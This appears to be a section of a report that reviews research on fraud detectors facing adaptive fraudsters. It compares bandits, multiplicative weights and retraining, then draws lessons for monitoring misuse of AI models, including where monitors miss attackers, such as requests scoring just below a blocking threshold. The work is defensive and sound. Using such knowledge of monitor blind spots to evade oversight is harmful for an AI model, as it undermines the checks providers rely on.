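*Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams* (Soemers, Brys and colleagues, 2018) used a simulation to measure how fraud changes in response to a detector. Whenever a detector caught a fraudster, the simulator banned the card and created a new fraudster. Uncaught fraudsters carried on, so those whose habits the detector tended to miss became more common. The researchers saved 25 payment streams generated against each detector and replayed them to all the others. The table gives the share of investigated payments that were fraudulent.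 XGBoost and random forest are standard classifiers, and the bandit is a method that keeps learning.

| Fraudsters had adapted to | XGBoost | Random forest | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 18.4% | 12.0% | 54.8% |
| XGBoost | 2.8% | 2.5% | 23.8% |
| Random forest | 11.4% | 4.9% | 48.1% |
| Bandit | 4.9% | 3.7% | 35.1% |

A company that used the random forest and replayed its records through XGBoost would expect XGBoost to score 11.4%. Against fraudsters who had adapted to XGBoost, it scored 2.8%. Standard regret is similarly misleading against reactive attackers, because it scores alternative monitors on attacks adapted to the monitor that was used. The simulated fraudsters didn't plan or share information, so real ones might adapt faster. The streams may also differ in how much fraud they contain, which would affect the percentages.

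### Tests of online learning on fraud

The bandit in this simulation treats each investigation as a choice between catching fraud now and learning something useful for later. It works as follows:

1. A decision tree sorts payments into groups with similar expected rewards, where the reward is the amount of the payment if it is fraudulent and zero otherwise.
2. The system keeps many prediction models, each trained on a different random part of the results.
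3. It picks one model at random and investigates the payment that this model considers most rewarding.
4. It uses the result immediately to update the tree and some of the models.

Because the models' predictions differ where there is little evidence, the system sometimes investigates payments that most of the models would not flag. On 48 hours of real payments, with one investigation every 800 seconds, 67% of the payments it selected were fraudulent. A version that also learned from unlabelled payments reached 72%, compared with 46% for the random forest and 38% for XGBoost. Across all 125 simulated streams, the rate was 39% for the basic version and 5% and 8% for the two standard classifiers.

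These differences are large, but Soemers and colleagues describe training the standard classifiers only once, before each test. The result therefore shows that learning from new labels works better than not learning, but not whether the bandit would outperform classifiers retrained daily. It also has no regret guarantee. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues doubt that a company could use such a method, because they expect investigators to ignore requests to check payments chosen only for being informative.

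The closest test of the algorithms with guarantees is a master's thesis, *FraudBench* (Maniscalchi, 2023), which uses 18 weeks of payments from an Italian banking group, with simulated fraud added. It trains 42 detectors on the first six weeks, one for each combination of six learning methods and seven sets of training data. It then compares them with a multiplicative-weights algorithm, from the same family as Hedge, over the other 12 weeks. The simulated attacker chooses types of fraud at random, cycles through them, or keeps sending whichever type does the most damage to the best detector. A missed fraud costs the full amount of the payment, and a false alarm costs as much as a manual check.

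On average, the multiplicative-weights algorithm lost 83% less than the mean loss, while the best single detector lost 81% less. The algorithm's loss was therefore about a tenth lower than the best detector's, and nobody could have identified that detector in advance. When the attacker targeted the best detector, the algorithm lost about €5.1 million, while a simple majority vote of the detectors lost €20.5 million, more than the average detector. Majority voting does badly when most detectors share a weakness, whereas multiplicative weights can give more weight to the minority that don't.

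This performance was much better than the theory guarantees. If each week counts as a round, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Hedge's bound for 42 detectors and 12 weeks is about 4.7, or 39% of the largest possible loss. But the thesis compares choosing among detectors with keeping one of them, not with retraining, and its fraud data are synthetic.

*Advancing Fraud Detection Systems Through Online Learning* (Paladini, Bernasconi de Luca and colleagues, 2023) also uses past performance to choose which classifier checks the next payment. It assumes that the attacker can see the bank's historical data, and concludes that online learning makes detection more robust. The study isn't independent support for the thesis, because Paladini and a co-author supervised Maniscalchi's work, and both studies rely on real bank data with artificial fraud. *Optimizing Credit Card Fraud Detection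 with Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms* (Gao, 2024) compares two bandit algorithms on 52 groups of payments and finds that one has lower regret, which doesn't help to decide between bandits and retraining.

FraudFox is the best evidence that a company can use continuous reweighting in practice. It combines the scores of several detectors and updates their weights with a Kalman filter, a statistical method that revises an estimate after each new observation. It can give more weight to recent orders and to orders close to the decision threshold, where fraud tends to collect. In a synthetic test where two detectors suddenly swapped roles, the system recovered whether or not it discounted old data, but it recovered faster when it did. Butler and colleagues say the system has reduced Amazon's losses, but they show this only in a chart without amounts, and they give no regret bound.

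None of these studies compares daily retraining with an algorithm that has a regret guarantee, using the same labels for both, so there is no good evidence that such algorithms do better. The results of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues suggest that reweighting adds little when there are few detectors and they are retrained daily. Maniscalchi's results suggest that reweighting helps when a company has many fixed detectors, doesn't know which to trust, and faces an attacker who targets the detector it currently favours.

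### What carries over to AI misuse

A company can put a price on fraud, which makes it much easier to choose a threshold. Suppose an order has price $v$, the profit margin is $m$, and the company loses a fraction $d$ of the price if the order is fraudulent. An investigation costs $c$, and bothering an honest customer costs $f$. Butler and colleagues show that the company should accept the order if the probability of fraud is below

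$$\frac{c+f+mv}{(m+d)\,v+f}$$

The limit is about 14% for a \$500 order and 43% for a \$50 order, assuming a 10% margin, a 90% loss on fraud, an investigation cost of \$5 and a customer cost of \$20. A provider of AI models has no comparable dollar figure for the harm of helping somebody make a weapon, so the 100-to-1 ratio in the running example is a judgement.

Banks can also repair much of the damage. UK Finance says they refund almost all victims of card fraud. Scam victims had received £243 million by the end of 2025, according to *Fraud victims get £243 million back*, a statement from Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR). A thousand missed card frauds at the average loss of £158 would cost £158,000, which a bank can pay back. A provider can't take back instructions for a biological weapon, and a single miss of that kind could be worse than all thousand frauds.

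Fraud is also frequent enough for regret bounds to be informative. The 2014–15 data contain about 131,000 fraudulent payments. If tactics changed as often as in the running example, they would change about 15 times in 296 days. For a bank with 16 detectors and immediate labels, the standard Fixed Share bound would then be about 88,000. This is weak but not vacuous, whereas the running example's bound of 6,430 exceeded its total of 1,000 attacks. Under the same assumptions about costs and false alarms as before, the bound that counts only disagreements would be about 4,300, or 3% of the frauds, compared with 20% in the running example.

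The most serious difference is in the labels. Customers tell a bank about many of the frauds it allowed, but the bank may never learn whether a payment it refused was genuine. An AI provider usually has the opposite problem, because users may complain when a harmless request is blocked but won't report receiving dangerous instructions. If the provider copied the banks' rule of treating undisputed payments as genuine, it would label every successful attack as harmless. Random audits have to replace the customers' reports, and in the running example they find far fewer misses.

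Fraudsters also have to turn stolen details into money, which gives banks another chance to stop them. In 2025, UK Finance's members disrupted 12,438 money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen funds. People who misuse a model also need an account, and banning it sets them back. But if they want information, they have it as soon as the model replies, and they may never need the provider again.

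Several practices from fraud detection don't depend on prices or victims. A provider could train one classifier on requests that reviewers have checked and another on a random sample of traffic, then average their scores so that older data doesn't outweigh the few recent findings. It could also direct some audits to requests just below the blocking threshold, where Amazon finds that fraud concentrates, though these audits would still miss attackers whose requests score very low. Old detectors are also worth keeping, since attackers may retry old methods.

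Displacement is harder to deal with because, if attacks on one model fall after its provider installs a better monitor, the attackers may have given up or moved to another company's model. UK Finance can look for such movements because its members report losses in every channel using the same categories. AI providers would need a similar shared count of misuse, and even that would leave out models that people run on their own computers.
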